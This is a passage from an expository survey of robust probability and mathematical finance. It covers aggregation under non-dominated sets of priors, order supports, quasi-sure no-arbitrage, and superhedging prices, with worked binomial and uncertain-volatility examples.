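The Hahn property can hold where separability fails. An example uses the earlier switching law, under which volatility rises permanently from 0.1 to 0.2 when the path first reaches 0.1. With deterministic volatilities as the generating class, this law is not separable, because the switching time can take uncountably many values. Let 𝒫 contain the switching law, the law L, and, for every s between 0 and 1, the law J_s whose volatility rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at time s. Let Φ contain L, all the laws J_s, and the switching law conditional on reaching 0.1 before time 1. This conditional law is carried by the paths whose volatility rises when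 they first reach 0.1. Each J_s gives those paths probability zero, because the probability that a path first reaches 0.1 exactly at time s is zero. We can therefore remove them from the carrying set of each J_s, which makes all the carrying sets disjoint.

The point masses together with λ do not have the Hahn property, because the first condition fails. Only the empty event is polar, so each point must have positive probability under some φ. The carrying sets are disjoint, so every point of S_φ must have positive probability under φ itself, which makes S_φ countable. Every function is therefore measurable after completion under Φ. But λ is one of the priors, so only Lebesgue-measurable functions are measurable after completion under 𝒫.

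### Keeping only quasi-continuous variables

Denis and Martini, and later Denis, Hu and Peng, avoid gluing by allowing fewer random variables. Suppose volatility never exceeds σ̄. Then, under every prior, the expected square of the integral of a step process H against B is at most σ̄² times the expected value of ∫H² dt. So if step processes approximate an integrand uniformly over all priors, their integrals converge uniformly too. A subsequence then converges quasi-surely, and its limit is the integral under every prior. This works only for integrands that have such a uniform approximation.

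This approach fits random variables that are *quasi-continuous*. X is quasi-continuous if for every ε > 0 there is an open set O with upper probability c(O) < ε such that X is continuous on the complement of O. A payoff of 1 if B₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise is discontinuous only where B₁ = 0. Under constant volatilities between 0.1 and 0.2, the event |B₁| < ε has upper probability below 8ε, so this payoff is quasi-continuous.

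Denis, Hu and Peng prove a monotone convergence theorem for decreasing sequences of quasi-continuous variables. Let 𝒫 be weakly compact, and let quasi-continuous variables Xₙ decrease quasi-surely to X. If, for each n, 𝔼[|Xₙ|1_{|Xₙ|>m}] tends to zero as m grows, then 𝔼[Xₙ] decreases to 𝔼[X]. The proof for variables between −C and C runs as follows.

1. For each n, choose a prior Pₙ under which the expected value of Xₙ is within 1/n of 𝔼[Xₙ]. By compactness, a subsequence of these priors converges weakly to some P in 𝒫.
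2. Fix m. For n ≥ m, the expected value of Xₙ under Pₙ is at most that of X_m.
3. Along the subsequence, the expected value of X_m under Pₙ tends to its expected value under P. If X_m is continuous, this is the definition of weak convergence. If it is only quasi-continuous, one can replace it by a continuous function with the same bounds that differs from it only on an open set of upper probability below ε. This changes the expected value by at most 2Cε under every prior.
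4. The limit of 𝔼[Xₙ] is therefore at most the expected value of X_m under P, for every m. Letting m grow and using ordinary monotone convergence under P shows that it is at most the expected value of X under P, and hence at most 𝔼[X]. It cannot be smaller, because X ≤ Xₙ quasi-surely.

Cohen finds this approach "in some ways unsatisfactory" because it excludes events that have well-defined probabilities under each prior. One example is the event that volatility is exactly 0.15. By step 3, the expected value of a bounded quasi-continuous variable under P^σ varies continuously with σ. But the probability of this event is 1 at σ = 0.15 and 0 at every other value, so its indicator is not quasi-continuous. The Hahn property relies on using such events to divide the space.

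Cohen also cites a result by Jocelyne Bion-Nadal and Magali Kervarec that, for quasi-continuous variables, a single measure can determine what is null. With the point masses on [0, 1], every nonempty open set has upper probability 1, so the quasi-continuous functions are the continuous ones. Two continuous functions that are equal almost surely under the uniform law λ are equal everywhere, so λ is enough to decide quasi-sure equality among them, although it does not dominate the point masses. The result is convenient for payoffs that depend continuously on the path, but it does not help someone who wants to condition on the volatility.

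### Sets of priors of class (S)

Liebrich and colleagues assume that a familiar tool works and ask what the set of priors must then be like, whereas the usual approach is to assume conditions that make the set tractable. Their answers use order supports. An order support of a probability measure is an event that has probability one under that measure and whose null subsets are all polar. A set 𝒫 is of *class (S)* if some set of probability measures has the same polar events as 𝒫 and all its members have order supports. The priors in 𝒫 need not have order supports themselves. For example, the half-uniform, half-point-mass laws Rₓ have none.

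A lemma by Liebrich and colleagues shows that one can always choose the replacement 𝒬 so that any two order supports overlap only in a polar event. By Zorn's lemma, there is a maximal family of pairwise singular probability measures that have order supports and give zero probability to polar events. If an event A were null under every member but not polar, then by class (S) some measure Q with an order support S would give A positive probability. Q conditional on A would then have the order support A ∩ S and be singular to every member, so the family would not be maximal. The maximal family therefore has the same polar events as 𝒫. If Q and R are now two members of the family, some event has probability one under Q and zero under R. The part of the overlap of their supports inside this event is null under R, and the part outside is null under Q, so both parts are polar.

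This is weaker than the Hahn property, which requires carrying sets that do not overlap. With countably many measures, one can remove the overlaps because a countable union of polar events is polar, but an uncountable union need not be. The Hahn property also restricts the random variables. The set consisting of the point masses and λ is of class (S), because the point masses alone can replace it, but it does not have the Hahn property.

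Liebrich and colleagues find class (S) in several models from economics and finance. In one model, of innovation, a state has an old component, whose law π everyone knows, and a newly discovered component, about which nobody knows anything. If there are countably many old states, all with positive probability, one can replace the set of all joint laws with those that each fix the new component at a single value s. The order support of such a law is the set of states with new component s.

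If the old component is continuous, their argument also needs the two components to be independent. Without independence, 𝒫 could include a law under which the old component is uniform and always equals the new one. That law is singular to every law that fixes the new component.

In the robust binomial model, an order support is a finite list of price histories. A law with two possible factors at each step allows at most 2ᵀ histories over T steps. Each has positive probability, so every nonempty subset of the list does too. Liebrich and colleagues conjecture that one cannot prove the class (S) property for Bouchard and Nutz's general framework.

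They also suggest using order supports to judge expert opinion. Suppose each expert is sure of one constant volatility, and a decision maker averages their opinions with a uniform weight over volatilities in [0.1, 0.2]. The resulting law M has no order support. An order support represents a definite set of relevant scenarios, so if we expect a real expert to have such a set in mind, we can tell M apart from a single expert's opinion.

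### What the classical tools require

The *essential supremum* of a family of random variables is the least random variable, in the quasi-sure order, that is at least as large as every member. Liebrich and colleagues call the space of quasi-surely bounded variables *Dedekind complete* if every family with an upper bound in the space has an essential supremum there. The space of Borel functions on [0, 1], with the point masses as priors, is not Dedekind complete. For example, the indicators of the single points in a non-Borel set A have no essential supremum, because any Borel upper bound is positive at some point outside A, and lowering it to zero there gives a smaller upper bound.

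The table shows which sets of priors admit each tool, according to Liebrich and colleagues.

| Tool | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|
| Kreps–Yan property | 𝒫 is dominated |
| Robust bipolar theorem | 𝒫 is of class (S) |
| Aggregation of consistent choices | 𝒫 is of class (S) and essential suprema exist |

The *Kreps–Yan property* concerns a convex cone C of payoffs that includes every payoff quasi-surely at most zero. In applications, C contains what an investor can obtain at no cost. Under the property, if the closure of C contains no payoff X with 0 ≼ X except zero, then there is a continuous linear function ξ that is at most zero on C and *strictly positive*, meaning that ξ(X) > 0 whenever 0 ≼ X and X is not quasi-surely zero.

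The case where C consists of the payoffs that are at most zero shows why the property requires domination. The resulting ξ gives a positive value to the indicator of every nonpolar event, so any family of disjoint nonpolar events is countable, by the same counting argument as for singular priors. For a given prior P, a maximal family of disjoint nonpolar P-null events is therefore countable, and removing its union leaves an order support S(P). A maximal family of disjoint nonpolar events that each lie inside the order support of some prior is also countable. These events cover everything except a polar event, and the corresponding priors P₁, P₂, ... have the same polar events as 𝒫. The mixture P* of these priors therefore dominates 𝒫. With constant volatilities between 0.1 and 0.2, no strictly positive ξ exists, because the uncountably many events "volatility is σ" are disjoint and nonpolar.

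The *bipolar theorem* of Brannath and Schachermayer describes a convex set C of nonnegative random variables through the measures under which every member has an integral of at most 1. The set must be *solid*, which means that if it contains X, it also contains every Y with 0 ≼ Y ≼ X. Let C° be the set of finite measures μ, null on polar events, with ∫X dμ ≤ 1 for every X in C. Under a single prior, if C is closed under convergence in probability, it contains every nonnegative X with ∫X dμ ≤ 1 for all μ in C°. In the robust version, C must be *order closed*, so that it contains the essential supremum of any increasing family of its members, even an uncountable one, whenever that supremum exists.

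When the priors are the point masses, a set described by measures need not be order closed. Let C consist of the nonnegative Borel functions that are zero almost surely under λ. The multiples of λ describe C, since ∫X d(tλ) ≤ 1 for all t > 0 only if ∫X dλ = 0. But C is not order closed, because it contains the indicators of all finite sets, which increase to the constant 1, and 1 is not in C. Liebrich and colleagues therefore use only measures with order supports in their theorem. They prove that, among convex solid sets, these measures describe exactly the order-closed ones if and only if 𝒫 is of class (S).

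To see why class (S) is necessary, take an event A that is not polar, and let C be the set of nonnegative variables that are zero on A. The indicator of A is not in C, so some measure in C° with an order support must give A a mass above 1. Hence every nonpolar event has positive mass under some measure with an order support. These measures, rescaled to have mass 1, have the same polar events as 𝒫.

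Aggregation requires both order supports and essential suprema. To see why essential suprema are needed, suppose every consistent family has an aggregator, and take a family of random variables with an upper bound. For each prior P, let X^P be the family's essential supremum under P alone. The variables X^P are consistent because the essential supremum under (P + P′)/2 equals X^P P-almost surely and X^P′ P′-almost surely. Their aggregator is the quasi-sure essential supremum of the original family.

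To obtain an order support for a prior P₀, we choose the constant 1 under P₀. Under any other prior P, we choose the indicator of an event that carries the absolutely continuous part of P with respect to P₀ and is null under the singular part. These choices are also consistent, as one can check by taking densities with respect to the average of the three measures involved. If they have an aggregator, it is the indicator of an order support of P₀. When P₀ is λ and the other priors are the point masses, the choices are 1 under λ and 0 under every δₓ, which is the earlier family with no aggregator.

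Conversely, let 𝒫 be of class (S) and suppose that essential suprema exist. We replace 𝒫 by measures Q whose order supports overlap only in polar events. Given nonnegative bounded choices X^Q, we set each X^Q to zero outside the order support of Q and take the essential supremum of the resulting family. On the order support of Q, this supremum equals X^Q, since otherwise we could lower it there and still have an upper bound.

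This gives an aggregator for the replacement measures, but some of the original priors might still lack order supports. Whether that can happen depends on Banach's measure problem, the question in set theory of whether some set has a probability measure that is defined on all its subsets and gives each point probability zero. Liebrich and colleagues show that, if no such set exists, every probability measure that is null on polar events has an order support whenever essential suprema exist. The standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that such a set exists, so they cannot be used to construct a model that has essential suprema but is not of class (S).

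### Enlarging the collection of events

The choices based on a non-Borel set A had no aggregator only because A was not an event. When the priors are the point masses, we can declare every subset of [0, 1] an event, and all consistent choices then have an aggregator. Klein and Köstenberger generalise this fix and use it to restore a classical duality.

For a single measure P, let L¹ be the space of random variables with finite expected absolute value, and L^∞ the space of bounded ones, both up to almost sure equality. Every continuous linear function on L¹ has the form f ↦ E[fg] for exactly one g in L^∞. In the robust version, finite signed measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to at least one prior replace L¹, and quasi-surely bounded variables replace L^∞.

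For a convex set of priors, this duality is an aggregation problem. Given a continuous linear function ℓ on the signed measures, the classical duality under each prior P gives a bounded random variable X^P with ℓ(μ) = ∫X^P dμ for every μ that is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The X^P are consistent because the average of two priors P and Q is also a prior, and its random variable equals X^P P-almost surely and X^Q Q-almost surely. A single random variable represents ℓ exactly when the X^P have an aggregator.

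Klein and Köstenberger assume that there is a set 𝒬 of probability measures with three properties.

1. The measures Q in 𝒬 have disjoint carrying events S_Q.
2. Each Q is absolutely continuous with respect to some prior.
3. Each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to a countable mixture of measures in 𝒬.

Their *Hahn extension* adds every union of events E_Q, with one E_Q chosen inside each S_Q, even if there are uncountably many Q. It also adds whatever other sets are needed to make the collection closed under complements and countable unions. For any new event A, each A ∩ S_Q is still one of the original events. Each prior P gives positive probability to only countably many of the S_Q, so one can define P(A) as the sum of P(A ∩ S_Q) over those Q.

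On the enlarged collection of events, the duality holds for every convex set of priors that meets the conditions. Klein and Köstenberger also prove that their enlargement is contained in any other that is complete under the priors and makes the quasi-surely bounded variables the dual of some normed space. The result does not depend on the choice of 𝒬.

For the point masses on the real line, the Hahn extension consists of all subsets. For the laws P^σ, it includes the event "the volatility lies in A" for every subset A of [0.1, 0.2], so the choices that had no Borel aggregator now have one. Klein and Köstenberger report that their conditions also cover Gaussian processes, robust binomial models, the Black–Scholes model with uncertain constant drift and volatility, and infinite sequences of observations from any model whose parameters one can estimate almost surely. If 𝒫 contains all its countable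 mixtures, the conditions are nearly the same as class (S). The main addition is that countably many of the order supports must together carry each prior.

That addition excludes the law M, which gives each single volatility probability zero. M cannot be extended to the new events either. The extension would give a probability to every subset of [0.1, 0.2] and zero to every single point, so it would solve Banach's measure problem for an interval. This is impossible under the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real line. A modeller who wants aggregators for all the constant volatilities therefore cannot weight them continuously, at least on the enlarged events.

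A more common enlargement is the *universal completion*, the collection of sets that belong to the completion of the original events under every probability measure. M extends to these sets, but there are too few of them for aggregation. If A is not Lebesgue measurable, the choice of 1 for volatilities in A and 0 for the others still has no aggregator, because the probability of a universally measurable event under P^σ is a Lebesgue-measurable function of σ. Liebrich and colleagues obtain a general result of this kind under the continuum hypothesis and conclude that the universal completion is "not a sensible choice if the aim is aggregation".

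### Testing a random variable one measure at a time

Aggregation builds a random variable from its versions under different measures. Langner and Svindland's 𝒫-sensitive sets involve the related task of deciding whether a given random variable belongs to a set 𝒞 by comparing it with the members of 𝒞 under one measure at a time.

The earlier counterexample with point masses extends to every set of priors that is not dominated, which proves one direction of their theorem on domination. Let 𝒞 be the set of indicators of events whose complement is not polar. Any probability measure Q has a null event N that is not polar, since otherwise Q would dominate 𝒫. The indicator of the complement of N belongs to 𝒞 and equals 1 almost surely under Q. The constant 1 therefore passes the test for every Q, but no member of 𝒞 equals 1 quasi-surely.

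Many sets that matter in practice are 𝒫-sensitive even without domination. Suppose 𝒞 is the set of all bounded X satisfying a collection of inequalities ∫X dμ ≤ r, where each μ is a finite signed measure that is null on polar events. Changing X on a μ-null event does not affect the inequality for μ, so one can check the inequalities one measure at a time. By a standard separation theorem, every convex set that is closed in the topology defined by these integrals has this form.

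Langner and Svindland extend the idea from sets to functions. They call a function f of random variables 𝒫-sensitive if, for every number r, the set of X with f(X) ≤ r is 𝒫-sensitive. They prove that these are exactly the functions of the form

f(X) = sup { f^Q(X) : Q in 𝒬 },

where 𝒬 is a set of probability measures that are null on polar events, and f^Q(X) does not change if one alters X on a Q-null event. The upper expectation has this form, with the priors as 𝒬 and the expected value under Q as f^Q. For an optimisation problem with such an f, Langner and Svindland give conditions under which one can solve the problem for each f^Q separately and then aggregate the solutions.

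## No-arbitrage and price bounds in robust finance

A trader may find a profitable strategy under each prior but be unable to combine them into one, because she has to trade before she learns which prior is right. This affects what counts as *arbitrage*, a chance of profit with no risk of loss. Financial models normally exclude arbitrage, since traders who exploited it would move prices until it disappeared.

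### Profit without risk under many priors

Consider a market that trades at dates 0, 1, ..., T, with a stock whose price at date t is Sₜ. All prices are in units of a riskless asset, so the interest rate is zero. Between dates t − 1 and t the trader holds hₜ shares, a number she chooses using only what she knows at date t − 1. Starting with no capital, she gains

G = h₁(S₁ − S₀) + ... + h_T(S_T − S_{T−1}).

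*Arbitrage and duality in nondominated discrete-time models* (Bouchard and Nutz, 2015) defines *quasi-sure no-arbitrage* to mean that any strategy whose gain G satisfies G ≥ 0 quasi-surely also satisfies G = 0 quasi-surely. An arbitrage is thus a strategy that almost surely loses nothing under every prior and gains with positive probability under at least one.

If the market is arbitrage-free under each prior, it is arbitrage-free under the whole set. Suppose a strategy has G ≥ 0 quasi-surely. Then G ≥ 0 almost surely under each prior, so G = 0 almost surely under each prior, which means G = 0 quasi-surely.

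The converse is false, since a set of priors can be arbitrage-free even if none of its members is. Suppose a stock costs 1 today, and that it surely rises to 1.1 under the prior P_up and surely falls to 0.9 under P_down. A trader certain of P_up could make a riskless profit by buying the stock, and one certain of P_down could do so by selling it short (borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later). A trader who considers both priors possible gains 0.1h under P_up and −0.1h under P_down from holding h shares. Unless h = 0, one of these is a loss, so the pair of priors is arbitrage-free.

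Burzoni and Maggis (2020), in *Arbitrage-free modeling under Knightian Uncertainty*, propose a stricter condition. It fails if some payoff is quasi-surely nonnegative, is not quasi-surely zero, and can be covered under each prior with no initial capital, by a strategy that may depend on the prior. In the example, the constant payoff 0.1 qualifies. Burzoni and Maggis argue that such a payoff reveals an inefficiency that every market participant recognises, even if they disagree about how to exploit it. This is convincing if each participant believes one of the priors, but if everyone is unsure which of the two is right, a price of 1 looks reasonable.

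Their condition also depends on more than the polar events. Adding the mixture (P_up + P_down)/2 leaves the polar events unchanged, but no strategy with zero initial capital covers 0.1 under the mixture, so the payoff is no longer objectionable. Burzoni and Maggis remark that the two conditions coincide for dominated sets, but the example shows that this holds only if the set contains a suitable mixture.

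### Martingale measures and the superhedging price

A *martingale measure* is a probability measure under which the current price always equals the expected next price given what is known so far. Under such a measure, no trading strategy has a positive expected gain, apart from technical exceptions involving infinite expectations. By a classical theorem, a market with a single prior P and finitely many dates is arbitrage-free exactly when some martingale measure is equivalent to P.

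Bouchard and Nutz extend this theorem to many priors under the following assumptions.

1. For each date t and price history ω, the modeller supplies a nonempty convex set 𝒫ₜ(ω) of laws for the next step.
2. The pairs (ω, P) with P in 𝒫ₜ(ω) form an *analytic* set, which means the image of a Borel set under a Borel function.
3. The set 𝒫 contains every law that one can build by choosing a member of 𝒫ₜ(ω) at each history, provided the choices depend measurably on the history.
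4. The stock prices are Borel functions of the history.

Traders may also buy or sell finitely many options at date 0 and hold them to the end. Let 𝒬 be the set of martingale measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to some prior and agree with the market prices of these options. Bouchard and Nutz prove that quasi-sure no-arbitrage holds if and only if every prior P has a Q in 𝒬 with P ≪ Q. By the definition of 𝒬, there is then also a prior P′ with

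P ≪ Q ≪ P′.

No-arbitrage therefore implies that these martingale measures exist, so their existence need not be assumed separately. No-arbitrage is also equivalent to 𝒫 and 𝒬 having the same polar events.

The second result concerns a seller who owes a payoff f at date T. The *superhedging price* π(f) is the least initial capital from which trading covers f quasi-surely. If the market is arbitrage-free, then

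π(f) = sup { E_Q[f] : Q in 𝒬 },

and some strategy covers f from exactly this capital, if it is finite. The theorem applies to all Borel payoffs and, more generally, to *upper semianalytic* ones, for which the event f > c is analytic for every number c.

The supremum need not be attained, even though the best strategy exists. Suppose the stock price never changes and 𝒫 contains all probability measures. Trading then produces no gains or losses, and π(f) is the supremum of f over all outcomes. A seller with that capital is covered, but if f has no largest value, no measure in 𝒫 gives f an expectation equal to π(f).

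By the same reasoning applied to −f, a buyer can pay at most −π(−f) and still hedge away every possible loss. If the two bounds differ, the arbitrage-free prices are exactly those strictly between them. If they coincide, some strategy reproduces f quasi-surely, and its cost is the only arbitrage-free price. Bouchard and Nutz also show that traders can reproduce every Borel payoff only if 𝒬 has a single member, which must then be concentrated on finitely many outcomes. Since 𝒫 has the same polar events as 𝒬, every measure in 𝒫 also gives probability zero to the set of all other outcomes.

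### The proof, one period at a time

Without a dominating measure, the usual proofs in spaces of random variables fail. Bouchard and Nutz instead solve the problem for a single period, where finite-dimensional geometry is enough, and then combine the periods.

Suppose there is one stock and its price change ΔS = S₁ − S₀ is not quasi-surely zero. Given a prior P, we construct the required martingale measure in three steps.

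1. Some prior P₊ gives a rise positive probability, and some prior P₋ does so for a fall. Otherwise buying or short-selling one share would be an arbitrage.
2. By convexity, R = (P + P₊ + P₋)/3 is also a prior. It satisfies P ≪ R, and both rises and falls have positive probability under R.
3. Reweight R by a density proportional to 1/(1 + |ΔS|), so that the expected values of max(ΔS, 0) and max(−ΔS, 0) are finite. Call them a and b. Multiply the density by b where the price rises and by a where it falls, and rescale the total to 1. The expected price change is now proportional to ba − ab = 0. The weights are all positive, so the resulting martingale measure Q is equivalent to R.

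Step 2 fails for P_up and P_down without their mixtures, because any probability measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to P_up makes a rise certain and so cannot be a martingale measure. Requiring convexity loses no generality here, because adding mixtures leaves the polar events unchanged, and both no-arbitrage and the superhedging price depend only on those events.

One of the two inequalities in the superhedging formula is easy to prove. If capital x and h shares cover f, then x + hΔS ≥ f quasi-surely, and taking expectations under any Q in 𝒬 gives x ≥ E_Q[f].

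For the other half, shift f by a constant so that π(f) = 0. For each measure R that some prior dominates and under which both expectations are finite, plot the point (E_R[ΔS], E_R[f]) in the plane. These points form a convex set. If the set did not come arbitrarily close to the origin, a line would separate the two, so there would be numbers y, z and α > 0 with

yΔS + zf ≥ α quasi-surely.

If z < 0, dividing by |z| shows that the trader could cover f with a negative initial capital, which contradicts π(f) = 0. If z ≥ 0, she could cover zf from a capital of α/2. Adding this hedge to the y shares would give a gain of at least α/2 with no initial capital, which is an arbitrage. Both cases are impossible, so there are measures R under which E_R[ΔS] and E_R[f] are both arbitrarily close to zero. Mixing a little of a measure whose expected price change has the opposite sign into each R gives a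 martingale measure and barely changes the expected payoff.

With several periods, one works backwards from date T. At each history, the superhedging price of the next period's value becomes the value to cover one period earlier. The one-period hedges together form the strategy. This requires the one-period markets to be arbitrage-free except on a polar set of histories, a condition that Bouchard and Nutz prove is equivalent to no-arbitrage in the whole market. The hedge must also depend measurably on the history, which is the reason for the assumption about analytic sets.

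### Finding the arbitrage-free priors

An arbitrage-free set of priors may contain individual priors that allow arbitrage, which raises the question of whether the definition is too weak. Blanchard and Carassus (2019), in *No-arbitrage with multiple-priors in discrete time*, note that a trader who hedges a simple option with one of the admitted volatilities may therefore be using a model that allows arbitrage.

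They prove, in the setting of Bouchard and Nutz, that quasi-sure no-arbitrage holds if and only if 𝒫 has a subset that has the same polar events and contains only arbitrage-free priors. For one stock over one period, we can build such a subset by choosing a prior P* under which the price can both rise and fall, and mixing it with each prior in 𝒫, with positive weight on both. Each mixture belongs to 𝒫 by convexity and is arbitrage-free because the price can still rise and fall under it. Each original prior is absolutely continuous with respect to its mixture, so the subset has the same polar events as 𝒫. For P_up and P_down, the subset consists of all mixtures that give positive weight to both.

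A modeller can therefore discard the troublesome priors without changing any superhedging price. Blanchard and Carassus show that discarding them also doesn't change the maximum worst-case expected utility she can achieve.

### A stock with two ranges of prices

In a one-step case of the robust binomial model, suppose a stock costs 1 today and will either fall to a value d in [0.8, 0.9] or rise to a value u in [1.1, 1.3], with any positive probabilities. As before, 𝒫 also contains the averages of these binomial priors. A *call option* with strike 1 pays max(S₁ − 1, 0), which is u − 1 after a rise and 0 after a fall.

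Under one binomial prior, the seller can reproduce the call exactly. She holds (u − 1)/(u − d) shares, so that her portfolio and the call change by the same amount between the two outcomes. The required capital is

(1 − d)(u − 1)/(u − d).

The calculation does not use the probabilities of the two moves, because they do not affect which outcomes are possible. The table gives the price and the hedge at the ends of the two ranges.

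| Down value d | Up value u | Price of the call | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The price increases with the size of either move, so the single-model prices range from 0.05 to 0.12. A seller who relied on the first row would charge 0.05 and hold half a share. If the stock then rose to 1.3, her portfolio would be worth 0.20 and she would owe 0.30.

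To hedge quasi-surely, she needs initial capital of 0.12 and a position of 0.6 shares. She must cover every price in the two ranges, because each has positive probability under some prior. At a price s, her portfolio is worth 0.12 + 0.6(s − 1). This equals 0 at s = 0.8 and 0.06 at s = 0.9, where the call pays nothing. For s between 1 and 1.3, it is at least the call's payoff, s − 1. Less capital is not enough, because hedging under the prior with values 0.8 and 1.3 alone requires 0.12.

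The buyer's bound is 0.05, so the arbitrage-free prices lie strictly between 0.05 and 0.12. At exactly 0.12, a seller who hedges never loses money and makes 0.06 if the stock falls to 0.9, so that price allows arbitrage.

If the stock moves by a factor from the same two ranges in each of two periods, the backward calculation gives a lower bound of 0.0525 and an upper bound of 0.1296 for the same strike. The upper bound comes from the factors 0.8 and 1.3 in both periods, and the lower bound comes from 0.9 and 1.1.

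*Quasi-sure essential supremum and applications to finance* (Carassus, 2021) gives a geometric formula for the one-period superhedging price. The *quasi-sure support* of S₁ is the smallest closed set that contains S₁ with probability one under every prior. Under regularity conditions on the payoff, the superhedging price is the least concave function that is at least as large as the payoff on this support, evaluated at today's stock price. In the example, that function is the straight line from (0.8, 0) to (1.3, 0.3), which has slope 0.6 and equals 0.12 at today's price.

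If the seller must cover every positive price, the least concave function above max(s − 1, 0) is s, so the superhedging price is 1 and she hedges by buying the share. Any hedge with fewer than one share fails at very high prices, and one with at least one share needs initial capital of at least 1 to keep its value nonnegative as the price falls towards zero. This bound is useless for pricing the option. The difference between 0.12 and 1 comes entirely from the assumption that prices outside the two ranges are impossible.

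The prior with the widest range does not give the highest price for every payoff. A contract that pays 1 if the stock ends between 1.1 and 1.2, and nothing otherwise, has a superhedging price of 2/3. The worst prior for its seller is the one where the stock ends at either 0.8 or 1.1, because this makes the payoff as likely as possible under a martingale measure.

Carassus's formula also holds in some markets with arbitrage. It requires only what she calls *absence of instantaneous profit*, which rules out any strategy that quasi-surely earns at least a fixed positive amount. Suppose the stock costs 1 and will either stay at 1 or rise to 1.1, each with positive probability under some prior. Buying it is an arbitrage, but no strategy guarantees a positive profit. The superhedging price of the call is 0, since a trader with no capital can borrow to buy one share. If the stock were certain to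 end above 1.05, a trader could start with any negative capital and still cover any bounded payoff by buying enough shares, so no finite superhedging price would exist.

### Uncertain volatility

In continuous time, the standard model for a stock price S is dSₜ = σₜSₜ dBₜ, where B is a Brownian motion and σₜ is the volatility relative to the price. Let 𝒫 contain the laws of S for all volatilities that stay between 0.1 and 0.2 and may depend on time and the past path. These include constant volatilities, so 𝒫 contains mutually singular priors.

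Consider a one-year call with strike 100 on a stock that costs 100 today, again with zero interest. For a constant volatility σ, the Black–Scholes formula gives the price

100 (2N(σ/2) − 1),

where N is the distribution function of the standard normal law. The result is 3.99 for σ = 0.1 and 7.97 for σ = 0.2. These are also the quasi-sure bounds for the buyer and the seller, even though volatility may vary in any way between 0.1 and 0.2.

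To see why 7.97 is enough, let v(t, s) be the Black–Scholes price at time t and stock price s with volatility 0.2. It satisfies

∂v/∂t + ½ · 0.2² s² ∂²v/∂s² = 0.

The seller starts with 7.97 and always holds ∂v/∂s shares. By Itô's formula under each prior, the difference between her wealth and v(t, Sₜ) changes at the rate

½ (0.2² − σₜ²) Sₜ² ∂²v/∂s².

The first factor is never negative, because σₜ is at most 0.2. The second derivative is not negative either. Under constant volatility, the final price is s times a random factor that does not depend on s, so v is an average of convex functions of s. The seller's wealth therefore never falls below v, and at the end it covers the payoff quasi-surely. Less capital would fail under the prior with constant volatility 0.2, where the stock is a martingale and the expected payoff is 7.97. (As usual in continuous time, strategies that risk unlimited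 losses along the way are not allowed.)

The same argument applies to any convex payoff. The average of a convex function's values after an equal rise and fall exceeds its value in the middle, and the excess grows with the size of the move, so larger moves make a convex payoff more expensive. A seller who charges 7.97 and then sees a constant volatility of 0.15 ends with an average surplus of 1.99 under that prior.

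For other payoffs, the worst case may not be a constant volatility. Suppose the bank sells the call with strike 100 and buys one with strike 110 to limit its loss, so that it owes max(S − 100, 0) − max(S − 110, 0). This payoff is convex near 100 and concave near 110. At constant volatilities between 0.1 and 0.2, its price ranges from 3.03 to 3.67. The most costly prior uses volatility 0.2 where the value is convex in the stock price and 0.1 where it is concave, so the superhedging price is higher than 3.67. It is lower than 7.01, the cost of hedging the two calls separately.

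If volatility had to be constant, 3.67 would be enough, because a trader who observes the path continuously could determine the volatility from an arbitrarily short initial stretch and then use the hedge for that volatility. For the single call, the upper bound is 7.97 whether or not volatility can change over time.

### Paths instead of priors

The *pathwise* approach dispenses with probabilities. The modeller specifies a set of possible price paths and requires the hedge to work on every one of them. *A unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in discrete time* (Obłój and Wiesel, 2018) compares this with central banks' use of scenarios in stress tests.

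One can translate a set of paths into a set of priors by taking all probability measures concentrated on finitely many of the paths. Each path then has positive probability under some prior, so a hedge works quasi-surely exactly when it works on every path in the set.

The reverse translation is harder. Obłój and Wiesel give the example of a stock that costs 1 and has one prior, under which its next price is uniform on [0, 2]. A contract pays 1 if the price falls to exactly 0. Its quasi-sure superhedging price is zero, since this event is polar. But if the hedge must work on every path in [0, 2], the seller needs 1/2 and must short half a share. Removing the price 0 from the set makes the two superhedging prices equal. A different payoff might require removing other points.

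Obłój and Wiesel prove that, under the structural assumptions of Bouchard and Nutz, a suitable set of paths always exists if the set may depend on the payoff. They also show that the quasi-sure price equals the superhedging price under a single probability measure, which also depends on the payoff. In the example with two ranges, the measure with values 0.8 and 1.3 gives the quasi-sure price of the call, and the measure with values 0.8 and 1.1 gives that of the contract that pays between 1.1 and 1.2. Obłój and Wiesel point out that such measures are generally not easy to find, so their result does not reduce robust pricing to an ordinary calculation with one model.

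Arbitrage has more possible definitions in the pathwise approach. A *strong* arbitrage earns a profit on every path, while a *one-point* arbitrage never loses and earns a profit on at least one path. Mark Davis and David Hobson gave an example in 2007 in which two calls on the same stock have different strikes but the same positive price. Buying the call with the lower strike and selling the other costs nothing, never loses, and earns a profit if the stock ends above the lower strike. If a trader is sure that the stock will not end above the lower strike, both calls are worthless to her, and she profits by selling one. There is therefore an arbitrage under every prior, but neither position profits on every path. Under the quasi-sure definition, the first position is an arbitrage if at least one prior gives the stock a positive probability of ending above the lower strike.

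Excluding only strong arbitrage is a weaker requirement. According to Obłój and Wiesel, it is equivalent, up to technical conditions on the traders' information, to the existence of at least one martingale measure on the chosen paths. The stock that stays at 1 or rises to 1.1 meets this requirement, because the measure under which it surely stays at 1 is a martingale measure. The stock does not meet the requirement of no quasi-sure arbitrage, under which every nonpolar event must have positive probability under some martingale measure, because the rise to 1.1 has probability zero under all of them.

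Paths to which no martingale measure can assign positive probability also complicate hedging. Obłój and Wiesel show that exploiting the arbitrage on these paths is not always enough to cover a payoff there without initial capital. In one of their examples, the stock price rises on every path, but the rise can be arbitrarily small. Covering a payoff of 1 requires a capital of 1, because any fixed number of shares earns a negligible profit on some paths.

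### A common order in place of a common prior

In *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2019) ask when the prices in a model could result from trade between people. In classical theory, these people share a prior, or at least agree on its null events. Burzoni and colleagues assume only that they share an *order*, a possibly incomplete ranking of payoffs that each person's preferences respect. Examples include the quasi-sure order, the pointwise order, the almost-sure order under one prior, and the order by expected payoff under one prior.

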